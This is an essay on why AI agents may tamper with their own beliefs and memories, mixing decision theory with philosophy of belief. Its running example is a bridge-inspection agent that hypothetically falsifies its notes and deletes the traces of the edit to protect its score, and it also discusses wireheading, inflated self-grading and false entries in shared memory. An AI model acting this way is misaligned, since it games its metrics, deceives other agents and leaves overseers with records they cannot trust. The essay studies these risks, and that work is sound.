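# Incentives for agents to tamper with their own beliefs and memories

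## What it means for an agent to change its own beliefs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. An agent's actions depend on its beliefs. Some agents can change their future beliefs without finding anything out, by altering their sensors, their records or the machinery they reason with. Belief tampering means changing one's own future beliefs for the effects of holding them, rather than because of evidence that they are true.

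Suppose a software agent looks after a city's bridges. On Monday it examines inspection photographs and writes in its notes file that a girder on one bridge is cracked. It keeps nothing else from Monday. On Friday a new session of the same agent reads the entry and decides whether to close the bridge to lorries. Before Monday's session ends, the agent can change "cracked" to "sound" in the file.

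Whether an agent that changes its own records is tampering with its beliefs depends on why it makes the change. Suppose an agent that inspects a bridge has recorded a crack in its notes, which it will use on Friday to decide whether to close the bridge. If new photographs show that the crack is a streak of rust and the agent changes the entry to "sound", it is revising its record on new evidence, and Friday's decision will be better informed. If the agent has no new evidence and makes the same change to keep the bridge open, because a closure would count against its monthly score, it is tampering with its beliefs. This is tampering even if the crack later turns out to be rust. If the agent leaves its notes alone but tells the city engineer that the bridge is sound, it is deceiving someone else, and its own later decisions will still take account of the crack.

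An agent can deceive itself by planting false evidence and later forgetting that it did so. The delay avoids two puzzles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes, which arise because philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on deceiving another person: the deceiver seems to need to hold a belief and its denial at once, and a trick should fail on a victim who knows about it. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and plants false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and her own forgeries lead her to believe sincerely that she was not involved. The bridge agent is in much the same position, except that the official has to count on forgetting, while the agent's sessions end by design.

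A language-model agent is a program built around a neural network that predicts text. Developers usually leave the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, fixed after training, so anything the agent keeps between sessions must be stored outside the weights. Developers therefore give the model tools for keeping files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets the company's model Claude create, read, edit and delete notes. Claude has a standing instruction to check these notes before doing anything else and to assume that its working context may be reset at any moment.

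### Acting without seeing everything

The standard formal setting for such an agent is a decision problem in which it never sees the full state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces this setting with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to it. The world has a set of states, and the current state and the robot's action determine the probability of each possible next state. After each action, the robot receives an observation that depends on the new state but need not reveal it. The robot's history is the full sequence of its past actions and observations. Because this history grows without limit, the robot keeps a summary called its belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in.

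Their smallest example is a robot in a row of four squares. The third square from the left is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot where it was. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. It should now assign a probability of 0.10 to the first square, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

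The agent has to store only these probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once an agent has a properly computed belief state, further details of its history would add no information about the current state of the world. The drawback is that if the belief state is altered, the agent has no stored history with which to correct it. Suppose somebody sets the probability of the fourth square to 1 while the robot is on the first. The robot heads west, into the wall, and does not see the goal. Given its belief state, it can only conclude that the move failed and left it on the fourth square. It stays certain and keeps heading west until two slips in a row happen to carry it to the goal.

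An agent also needs a ranking of outcomes to choose between plans. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a plan is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under the plan. Reward is the score a learning agent receives as it acts, which its designers train or build it to maximize. A high reward does not guarantee that the designers get what they wanted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) starts from the concern that an agent may find a way to collect reward without doing the task.

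### Four places to intervene

Many theoretical models rule all this out by placing the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, so her actions can change her. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring) makes the corresponding point that in the real world an agent's memory is part of the environment, and the environment can modify it.

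*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six things that such an agent might corrupt. Two are the reward signal and the function that computes it. The other four affect what the agent believes: the sensor signal, the mapping from the world to that signal, the stored belief, and the routine that updates it. For studying tampering, it is more convenient to sort interventions by what information the agent has available afterward, which gives four places to intervene.

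Closest to the outside world are the observations. The bridge agent could fix a picture of a sound girder in front of the inspection camera. Its notes and its reasoning stay as they were, and the later session reads a faithful record of a false scene. (Researchers call any mechanism that lets an agent replace its observations with ones of its own choosing a delusion box.)

The edited note belongs to the memory store, a record outside the weights that an agent writes and later reads. The camera worked, but the later session is wrong about the past. Orseau and Ring count a record as true only if it has one entry for every step the agent has taken and each new version leaves all earlier entries unchanged. This standard rules out overwriting an entry, even in good faith. To meet it, the bridge agent would have to keep the old line and add another below it, recording that the crack was rust.

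A doctored memory entry can also affect tasks unrelated to its subject. Agents of the kind studied in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) store lessons from programming tasks as written skills, and a repair rule learned from one family of problems may later enter the prompts for different ones. The entry can mislead other agents too. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that several agents can share, where an agent that writes a false entry deceives the others in the same act as it tampers with its own later beliefs.

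An agent can change what it infers from the camera and the file without altering either. Its predictive model turns a history or belief state into forecasts of what actions will cause. If the bridge agent alters this model so that cracks of this size no longer predict a collapse, Friday's session reads an accurate note about the crack and leaves the bridge open. An agent can also alter the routine that updates its beliefs. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. The robot might overwrite the memory address that holds the belief, or replace the updating routine with one that returns the most rewarding belief regardless of sensor input.

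The last place an agent can change its beliefs is in its weights, or in the program that runs it. A language model has no separate forecasting part to adjust, so a change to its weights may shift its forecasts, skills and preferences together. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) distinguishes agents that rewrite their own prompts or code around a frozen model from agents that update the weights while in use. A model can now make such updates itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them without a training run. Its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. The edit was meant to improve accuracy, so it is not tampering, but a model could use the same access to tamper with its beliefs. After such a change, the agent judges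 its notes and observations differently, even if they are exactly the same as before, and it may have kept no record of how it used to judge them.

### What true beliefs are good for

An agent ordinarily has reason to keep its beliefs accurate because it will act on them. If the bridge agent's goal is that nobody gets hurt, a false entry makes its own later session worse at achieving that goal. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) reports a view among psychologists that human memory of past events is mainly useful for the future, because it supplies the pieces from which people build plans. An agent may even do well to accept a delay for the sake of accuracy, as when the office robot stops to read a sign.

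Beliefs can also matter to an agent apart from how it acts on them. A belief may be pleasant to hold, or a designer may have tied reward to the belief or to a written record of it. These incentives need not favour accuracy. If the city scores its agent by the number of bridges that the notes list as sound, the agent scores higher by listing a bridge as sound, whatever the bridge's condition.

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a thought experiment in which neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached. She picks two years of experiences from a library, and while she is in the tank she doesn't know she is there. Then she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her outside, and Nozick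 tells his readers to ignore the question of who will service the machines. These details remove the practical uses of true belief, leaving the question of whether it matters to her that the novel is real.

Nozick argued against plugging into the experience machine on the grounds that people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings have made. When he returned to the machine in 1989, he put part of the point in terms of belief: "We want our beliefs, or certain of them, to be true and accurate".

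Most people who hear the story side with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a 2014 study by Weijers, in which 84% of participants were averse to plugging in, and a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, which used a shorter version of the story and found that 71% were. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seem to have been resisting the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might malfunction, so these figures support the intrinsic value of reality less strongly than they appear to.

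The machine is useful however people vote, because it separates two ways of judging a plan. Present-belief scoring judges a plan by what the agent now expects the world to be like if it follows the plan. Someone who wants to write a novel and scores her options this way will stay out of the tank, because she knows she won't write a novel there. Future-belief scoring judges a plan by what the agent will later believe the world to be like, which gives the tank a very high score. Theories of well-being divide in a similar way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard desire theory holds that a life goes better when the world matches the person's desires, while on a subjective variant she need only believe that it does.

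A person who evaluates her options using her present beliefs may still choose to enter the experience machine. If she desires only pleasant experiences, she can accurately predict that the machine will supply them. What an agent can gain by tampering therefore depends both on what its utility or reward is defined over and on whether outcomes are evaluated using its present or future beliefs.

### Three senses of "incentive"

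Suppose that in Friday's session the agent finds that the entry about the crack is gone. The agent may have had an incentive to remove it, but "incentive" can refer to several different explanations.

By Everitt and Hutter's definition, a planning agent has an incentive for a behaviour, or for a change to its environment, if that contributes to optimizing its objective. For a tampering incentive, they also require that the agent be able to bring the change about. They treat incentives as a guide to the plans agents would choose in the limit of increasing capability, and they grant that training data, the training algorithm and even random seeds affect what actual systems do.

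Training can produce the same behaviour in a system that makes no such plan. Suppose a language model grades its own work during training and receives the grade as its reward. Whenever it happens to grade generously, training reinforces whatever led it to do so, and the model can come to inflate its grades routinely without ever predicting that this will increase its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines this possibility. Wireheading is obtaining a high reward by interfering with how the reward is measured instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

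Some biases only look purposeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother, Allison, who believes against most of her evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Some philosophers hold that she never intended to deceive herself, and that her wish or her fear distorts how she reads the evidence. Because the resulting belief calms her, it looks like something she arranged. Software can give the same impression without even a wish or a fear. A program that condenses old notes may drop the line about the crack simply because it drops most short lines, and the result will look as if somebody had been protecting a score.

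One way to tell these three cases apart is to change the payoffs. If the city stops counting closures against the agent, a planner that has registered the change no longer has that reason to delete the entry. A trained habit may well persist until further training weakens it. The careless condensing program will keep losing short lines, including those about sound bridges.

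## Whether a belief can be adopted by decision

An agent can have a strong incentive to hold a belief but no way to acquire it. Philosophers have studied this difficulty mainly in people, who cannot directly rewrite their own memories. Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can adopt at least some beliefs by deciding to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most recent writers reject this view if "deciding" means producing a belief immediately by an act of will, the way a person can picture a pine tree.

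In a well-known 1988 argument, William Alston challenged the idea that people can adopt a belief by decision, mostly by asking readers to try. He asked them to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony, and to suppose that they want the money much more than the truth. Alston found that he had no such power and doubted that anybody has. Sharon Ryan replied in 2003 that a driver may be just as unable to run over a mother and child for a million dollars, although she drives past them freely. Her example weakens the inference from "I can't bring myself to do it" to "I have no control over it", but it does not show that anyone can adopt a belief for money.

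### Williams's argument

Alston's test concerns what human beings happen to be able to do. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams had argued for the stronger conclusion that the nature of belief makes believing at will impossible. He contrasted this with blushing. People cannot blush at will, but a creature built a little differently might.

Suppose a woman's brother is missing at sea. She has little evidence either way, but she wants to believe he is alive because the belief would comfort her. Williams's argument applies to her as follows.

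1. Beliefs aim at truth. If she believes that her brother is alive, she takes it to be true that he is alive.
2. If she could acquire this belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true.
3. Having done so, and being fully aware of it, she could not both regard the result as a belief of hers and know that she had acquired it at will.
4. She could therefore never recognize any belief as one that she had acquired at will.
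5. If she had the ability to believe at will, she would have to know that she had it. She could not know this if she could never recognize a case of having used it.
6. So she does not have the ability.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that she could not regard a state as a belief while knowing that she had produced it at will. If a friend asks why she thinks her brother is alive, she can only answer that she decided to think so, and her decision is not evidence that he is alive. She can still act as if he were alive, for instance by paying the rent on his room. Philosophers call this acceptance, and they generally agree that people can do it at will.

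Williams used the phrase "aim at truth" to mean that people assess beliefs as true or false, that believing something is the same as believing that it is true, and that saying "I believe he is alive" is a guarded way of claiming that he is. He did not mean that beliefs have purposes. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, objects that people can also call what they imagine true or false, even though imagining does not aim at truth. Many later philosophers therefore make the stronger claim that an attitude that does not aim at truth is not a belief.

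The handout also identifies a separate argument in Williams's passage, about the moment before the decision. The woman would have to set out to produce a state regardless of its truth, and Williams doubted that she could seriously think of such a state as a belief. But this description of her choice is ambiguous. She might be choosing to have a belief that is held without regard to truth, which does sound impossible. Or she might be choosing to have an ordinary belief, but making that choice without regard to truth, and it is less obvious why she could not do that.

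The view that willed belief is self-contradictory predates Williams. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, argued that people cannot believe a proposition unless it appears true to them. He reasoned that if they could believe one without a compelling reason, they could make things appear to them however they wanted.

### Forgetting the decision, or outgrowing it

Barbara Winters published the best-known criticism of Williams's argument in 1979. She pointed out that a belief can begin for one reason and continue for another. A person might first learn where the Louvre is from a schoolteacher, and later go to Paris and see it. Similarly, the sister might will herself to believe that her brother is alive and then receive a letter from him. She could then say, without contradiction, that she first believed it because she had decided to. Winters thought that a person cannot believe something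 while also believing that nothing except her own will sustains it, which is a much weaker claim than Williams needed.

Winters also denied that people must notice themselves using an ability before they can know they have it. Friends could watch the sister use the ability and tell her about it. She might even have it without knowing. Buckareff (2014), in *Deciding to Believe Redux*, reports that philosophers widely regard this criticism as successful, although he has doubts about abilities that people never notice themselves using.

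The reply leaves the start of the process unexplained. The pupil had a belief from the beginning because a schoolteacher's word is some evidence of where the Louvre is, but the sister's decision is no evidence about her brother. *"Believing at will is possible" − or is it?* makes this objection to Winters, arguing that new evidence can explain how a willed belief survives but not how the state was a belief before the evidence came.

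In 1990 Jonathan Bennett imagined a people called the Credamites. Now and then a Credamite wills himself to believe something for which he has some, but not conclusive, evidence. He acquires the belief immediately and immediately forgets how he got it. He is never in the position that Williams thought impossible, because once he holds the belief he no longer knows that he willed it. Bennett then looked for another reason why human belief is involuntary, but found none that satisfied him.

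An opponent can reply that the Credamites' achievement is unlike other voluntary acts, since a person who raises her arm does not have to forget having raised it. In 1994 Dion Scott-Kakures developed a related worry. A person who plans to acquire a belief does not yet have it, and nothing in her present outlook supports it. To carry out the plan, she must come to see things in a way that this outlook does not support. Scott-Kakures called the break between the two outlooks a cognitive blind spot, and argued that nobody can guide a basic action (one that a person does without doing anything else in order to do it) across such a break. Dana Radcliffe answered that the planner need not regard the intended belief as unjustified merely because she does not hold it yet.

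### Beliefs that make themselves true

In 2015, Rik Peels attacked a different step, Williams's assumption that a person who believes at will must do so whether or not the belief is true. Peels imagined Dr. Transparent, a scientist with a perfectly reliable mind-reading device. Dr. Transparent promises a visitor $10 if, within a minute, she comes to believe that she will receive $10, and nothing if she comes to believe that she will not. She knows all this. Whichever belief she forms will be true, so she can choose the profitable one without disregarding the truth.

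Andrew Reisner described a similar case with numbers in 2013. A machine reads Alice's mind and displays a number that depends on the number she expects it to show. If she expects a number *n* of zero or more, it displays *n*/2 + 1. If she expects a negative number, it displays *n*/2 − 1. If she expects 6, the machine will display 4, and once she works this out she can no longer expect 6. But if she expects 4, it will display 3. Only 2 and −2 are stable, because only then does the machine display the number she expects. Alice could apparently move from one to the other while knowing, each time, what the display will show.

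Gregory Antill has questioned whether Dr. Transparent's visitor has good enough evidence to form either belief. She knows that if she believed she would be paid, her belief would be true, and she knows the same about believing that she won't be paid. But if this were sufficient evidence that she will be paid, it would equally be sufficient evidence that she won't, and she cannot have sufficient evidence for both. *"Believing at will is possible" − or is it?* grants Peels that her evidence is good enough, but objects to his claim that it stays the same when she forms the belief. If she sees the situation in exactly the same way just before and just after, it is unclear what her starting to believe consists in.

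Peels could perhaps give up the claim that the evidence of Dr. Transparent's visitor stays the same, since people can usually notice when they have formed a belief. Even so, his example does not help someone who wants to believe a comforting falsehood. The visitor ends up with a true belief and knows why it is true, but a sister's belief that a sailor will come home does not make him return.

### What remains of the case against believing at will

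In 2006, Pamela Hieronymi argued that belief is not voluntary, and her argument does not depend on what people remember. She counts an activity as voluntary if someone can do it immediately for practical reasons, such as money. Someone who believes that the brother is alive has answered the question of whether he is alive. The comfort this belief would bring is relevant to a different question, whether the belief would be good to have. People cannot settle whether he is alive using considerations that they themselves think are irrelevant to that question.

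Kieran Setiya objected that the same reasoning would show that nobody can voluntarily intend to form a belief. Hieronymi accepted that result. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person is offered a prize for merely intending to drink a toxin, gives some independent support to the idea that it is hard to form an intention just to earn a reward for having it.

Buckareff's own argument uses the example of a woman who considers only the benefits of believing something, forms the intention to believe it, and stays aware of what she is doing. She has not considered whether it is true. If somebody asks her, she can honestly say that believing it would be worthwhile, but that does not answer the question, so she does not yet believe it. Winters's point about how beliefs survive does not help, because she never acquires the belief. If some outside intervention planted the belief in her at that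 moment, she would have it, but not through her own action.

Buckareff restricts his conclusion to decisions made for practical reasons alone, and he does not claim to rule out decisions based on a mixture of benefits and evidence. Several voluntarists rely on cases that he leaves open. Carl Ginet's example is a driver, fifty miles from home, who decides to believe that she locked the front door. Blake Roeber's is a person walking towards a blurred road sign. From far off, the walker should have no opinion about what the sign says, and from two feet away he should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that at some point in between, the walker's evidence supports believing and withholding judgment equally, and he can choose.

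Levy and Mandelbaum (2014), in *The Powers that Bind*, deny that people can do even this much directly. They grant that a person can adopt a policy of relying on a claim in her reasoning. But if she learns a moment later that the claim is false, she will be no more surprised than she would have been before adopting the policy. By this test, Ginet's driver has decided to stop worrying about the door, but her confidence that she locked it has not changed.

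The disagreement about borderline cases is hard to settle, partly because the two sides mean different things by "voluntary". But Hieronymi and Buckareff seem right to argue that an agent that wants a belief only for its effects cannot consciously adopt it just by deciding to.

### Indirect routes

Alston distinguished four kinds of control that a person might have over her beliefs. The first is direct control, which she has over picturing a pink elephant. The second is immediate but also depends on things outside her, as when she turns on a light. Richard Feldman pointed out that people have this kind of control over some beliefs, since anyone can come to believe that the lights in her office are off by going there and switching them off. The third, long-range control, takes sustained effort towards a chosen result, like training for a marathon. A person might try to change her politics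 this way by choosing what she reads and whom she sees. The fourth and weakest, indirect influence, covers cases where she isn't aiming at a particular belief, or is but has little chance of acquiring it. Alston thought that people have no reliable control over most of their beliefs beyond such influence.

Blaise Pascal gave the standard example of the indirect route. In the *Pensées* (1670), he argued that believing in God is the better bet. He recognized that someone might accept this argument and still be unable to believe. He advised such a person to follow those who had started in the same position, by "taking holy water, having masses said", and expected belief to come in time.

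Levy and Mandelbaum observe that when Pascal's route to belief succeeds, the convert still remembers setting out to change his mind, but he now sees the evidence differently. Looking back, he thinks that he manipulated himself into a belief that happens to be well supported. Pascal's route therefore gets around Williams's argument without any loss of memory, though it is slow and may fail.

Surveys of ordinary opinion have done little to settle how much control people have over their beliefs. John Turri, David Rose and Wesley Buckwalter found in 2018 that most participants agreed that characters in short stories could choose what to believe. But Nikolaj Nottelmann and colleagues showed in 2023 that participants call a belief "chosen" even when the character acquired it by obviously indirect means. Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people attribute more control over beliefs to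 others than to themselves. This fits Alston's introspective report fairly well, since people know their own evidence better than anyone else's.

### What write access to memory changes

The bridge agent can adopt a belief without attending mass to acquire it. It can edit its notes on Monday, and Friday's session will believe the new entry. Whether such software really has beliefs is contested. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, take a belief to be roughly an attitude of treating something as true, which shows in how an agent reasons and acts. Friday's session is in a "belief-like state", a term they say can replace "belief" with little loss.

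In Alston's terms, the edit gives the agent something like the control a person has over a light switch. The control is indirect, because the agent acquires the belief by altering a file and later reading it, but it is quick and works nearly every time. Levy and Mandelbaum think that speed and reliability could eventually blur the line between indirect and direct control. They describe a patient, apparently in a vegetative state, who answered questions by imagining either a game of tennis or a walk through a familiar place while a scanner recorded his brain activity. They suggest that, with enough practice, someone using such a device might answer without having to think about tennis. A person with a reliable method of changing her beliefs might likewise learn to change them without intermediate steps.

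They also say that to form a belief for reasons unconnected with its truth, a person must either forget that she formed it that way or change her view of the evidence. People can do neither directly. An agent with write access to its memory can do the first by deleting a line.

Williams wrote about people, but his argument extends to agents that edit files. Suppose that on Monday the agent changes the entry to "sound", and the file also keeps a line recording that it did so to avoid a closure. When the agent reads both lines in Friday's session, it knows the word "sound" was chosen without regard to the girder's condition, so it has no reason to believe the girder is sound. For the edit to work, the agent must also remove the record of having made it.

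That may take more than one deletion. A log may list the changes to the file, the inspection photographs may still show the crack, and the deletions may themselves leave traces. Levy and Mandelbaum describe a similar regress in people. To change her view of the evidence at will, a person would have to alter her memory of having changed it, then her memory of that alteration, and so on. A software agent may be able to stop the regress, because it has a finite number of files and can sometimes delete an entry without creating another. General knowledge is harder to remove. If Friday's session knows that earlier sessions could edit the notes and had a motive to do so, it has grounds to suspect every convenient entry. Williams thought that a person could not "even suspect" that she had willed a belief and still hold it.

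If the agent alters its predictive model instead of its notes, it is following Pascal more closely. It could honestly record both the crack and the alteration, and Friday's session would still read the whole history and conclude that Monday's session had been right to stop worrying.

Belief tampering would be possible even if Williams were right that no one can believe at will. Monday's session performs an ordinary action, and Friday's session believes what it reads in its notes, as it was built to do. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* (2025) even argues that people have freedom over their beliefs because they can deceive themselves and can monitor and control their own thinking.

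### Whether benefits can be reasons for belief

Whether an agent can bring about a belief is a separate question from whether the belief's benefits can ever be good reasons to hold it. W. K. Clifford's essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) opens with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea and has serious doubts about his ship. He stifles them until he feels sincerely confident, and the ship sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to his confidence. Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence.

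Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, sets out Clifford's reasons for condemning unsupported beliefs. Such a belief lends false support to other beliefs and encourages a habit of credulity. Beliefs also lead to actions that affect other people. Oya finds the point about credulity circular, because the supposed harm is more unsupported beliefs. He suggests the simpler defence that evidence is a sign of truth and true beliefs help people do what they intend. For example, someone who knows the cinema is closed will not waste an evening walking there.

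William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He agreed that people usually cannot choose their beliefs. Someone with two one-dollar bills, for example, cannot believe that they add up to a hundred dollars just by wanting to. But he thought that a person may go beyond the evidence when she faces a "genuine option", which is a choice that is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if she could seriously believe either possibility, and forced if suspending judgment has the same practical result as rejecting one of them. It is momentous if, for example, the opportunity will not return. James had religious faith chiefly in mind. He argued that the aim of believing truths can conflict with the aim of avoiding falsehoods, since a person who believes nothing avoids every falsehood but also misses every truth. Clifford's rule gives priority to avoiding falsehoods, but James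 thought that a person facing a genuine option may risk a mistake for the chance of believing a truth.

Oya argues that Clifford and James both assumed doxastic voluntarism, and that if Williams is right there can be no rules about forming beliefs at all. This seems hasty in Clifford's case. His shipowner becomes confident by suppressing his doubts over time, not simply by deciding to, and he could have had the ship inspected. Clifford also thought that people should examine the evidence patiently, which a person can do without being able to believe at will. The objection is more serious for James, because he needs the believer to choose what to believe when the evidence does not settle the question.

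Later philosophers have sharpened the dispute by distinguishing reasons that bear on whether a proposition is true from reasons for being in the state of believing it. For the sister, a letter in her brother's handwriting is a reason of the first kind, and the comfort she would get from believing he is alive is a reason of the second. Many philosophers hold that only the letter is a reason to believe he is alive, though they can allow that the comfort is a reason to do something, such as avoid the coastguard's reports.

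Pragmatists about belief reject this restriction. Susanna Rinard argued in 2017 that the rationality of a belief depends on the same things as the rationality of any other state, so moral and prudential considerations can be reasons for it. In 2020, Barry Maguire and Jack Woods made the stronger claim that all authoritative reasons for belief are practical. They grant that future work on voluntarism could undermine their position, since it is strange to say that anybody ought to believe for practical reasons if nobody can.

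The dispute has limited bearing on tampering. Both sides can agree that the bridge agent has a reason to edit its notes if it wants only a good monthly score, because editing is an action. They can also agree that on Friday it believes the entry because the entry is evidence, although misleading evidence, and not because the belief would improve its score.

### Epistemic bribes

The benefits so far have been comfort, money or a good score, but in 2013 Hilary Greaves described a case in which the benefit is accuracy. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Whether they come out to play depends on *q*, her credence (degree of belief from 0 to 1) that there is a child in front of her. Each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − *q*/2. If Emily believes what she sees, *q* is 1, and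 each child comes out with probability 1/2. If she can persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, *q* is 0, and all ten are certain to come out. Greaves called this an epistemic bribe, because Emily can gain ten true beliefs by adopting one false one.

The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. If Emily believes what she sees, she is exactly right about the child in front of her and has a credence of 0.5 about each of the other ten. Her score is (0 + 10 × 0.25)/11, or about 0.23. If she takes the bribe and denies that the child is there, she is completely wrong about that child and exactly right about the other ten, so her score is 1/11, or about 0.09. It seems, then, that if Emily wants to be accurate, she should deny what is in plain view. Greaves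 thought that this would not be rational in the ordinary sense.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that the calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, she must also reject every claim that implies there is one, such as "there is a child in front of me and the first summerhouse child will come out". Each of the eleven children is either outside or not, which gives 2,048 possible combinations, and Joyce and Weatherson score Emily on every proposition she could build from these. Their formulas give about 0.25 if she believes what she sees and 0.5 if she takes the bribe.

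The bribe now looks bad because no consistent set of credences can do worse than the one Emily has after taking it. She is certain of one exact combination, with no child in front of her and ten others outside. The true combination differs only in that there is a child on the grass in front of her. Half of all propositions have the same truth value in both combinations, so she is exactly right about those and completely wrong about the rest.

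Joyce and Weatherson prove that bribes fail when the agent becomes certain of a completely specific falsehood, but they suspect that milder bribes will often improve accuracy. Suppose that Emily is unsure whether there is a child in front of her and gives each of the eleven possibilities a credence of 0.5. If she lowers her credence about the child in front of her to 0.25, all ten other children will certainly come out, and she will know it. Her inaccuracy score across all the propositions starts at about 0.25. After the change it will be about 0.28 if the child is there and 0.03 if not. She thinks these equally likely, so she expects a score of about 0.16. If she wants accuracy, she has reason to make the change, although she has no evidence for the lower credence.

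The original bribe also remains attractive to anyone who cares about only a few questions. Joyce and Weatherson note that meteorologists commonly score rain forecasts one day at a time and ignore the connections between days. An agent scored on eleven separate predictions would score better by taking Emily's bribe.

Some ways of replacing beliefs for the sake of accuracy seem harmless. In 2000, David Christensen imagined meeting an expert on fish at a party while owning a special device. The device finds a proposition about fish on which the two disagree and replaces his belief with the expert's. Schwarz, in *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, asks why this seems acceptable when Emily's bribe does not. He imagines that Emily has a similar device, a button that changes her beliefs. Since she can still see the child, the button would have to change more than one belief. It might also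 make her believe that she has taken a drug that causes hallucinations of children.

Schwarz points out that remembering the change would support Christensen's new belief but undermine Emily's. If Christensen believes that a certain fish has blue stripes, and remembers using the device, he can infer that the belief probably came from the expert and is probably true. If Emily remembers pressing her button, she knows that she gave herself a belief about a drug without any evidence for it, and she can hardly go on believing it. For the belief to last, the button would also have to make her forget that she pressed it. Even then, Schwarz is inclined to think that she should not press it. Many true beliefs about fish might make up for a false one, but Emily would be wrong about whether she can trust her own eyes.

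## Why an agent normally loses by falsifying its own records

The practical case for keeping records accurate rests on a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". If an agent can make an observation before it acts, without giving anything up, and will use what it learns rationally, then observing first never lowers its expected utility and may raise it.

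Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Ayer's example of someone considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. She can work out one probability that Eclipse will win from the fact that the champion jockey will ride the horse, and another from everything she knows. Each probability is correct relative to the evidence used, so Ayer asked why she should base her bet on the second. Good answered that she can expect to do better by using more evidence. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had reached similar results before him.

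### The bridge case with numbers

Suppose the bridge agent puts the chance of a crack in the girder at 0.2 before Monday's session looks at the photographs. Opening a sound bridge on Friday is worth 10, opening a cracked one is worth −100, and closing the bridge is worth 0 either way. The photographs will show whether the girder is cracked, but Friday's session will have only the note. Friday's decision could depend on the girder's condition in four ways.

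| What Friday's session does | Girder sound (0.8) | Girder cracked (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the bridge only if the girder is sound | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Always closes the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always opens the bridge | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Opens the bridge only if the girder is cracked | 0 | −100 | −20 |

With an accurate note, Friday's session opens the bridge only if the girder is sound, and the expected value is 8. If Monday's session erases the note, Friday's session has to rely on the original probability of 0.2. Opening the bridge would then be worth −12 on average, so Friday's session closes it and gets 0. The difference of 8 is the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected utility rises when it can learn something before acting.

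If Monday's session writes "sound" whatever the photographs show, and Friday's session trusts the entry and so always opens the bridge, the expected value is −12. Falsifying the note loses even more when Monday's session has seen a crack, because an honest note then leads to 0 and a false one to −100.

### Good's proof

An agent that looks before choosing can pick a different act for each thing it might observe, instead of having to pick one act for every case. P(E) is the probability of observing E, and U(a | E) is the expected utility of act a if the agent observes E.

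1. Without looking, the agent picks the single act with the best average. Its expected utility is the maximum, over all acts a, of Σ P(E) × U(a | E).
2. If it looks first, it picks the best act for whatever it observes. Its expected utility is Σ P(E) × (the maximum, over all acts a, of U(a | E)).
3. For each observation, the best act for that observation is at least as good as the single act from step 1.
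4. Weighting these comparisons by P(E) and adding them up preserves the inequality, so the total in step 2 is at least as large as the total in step 1.

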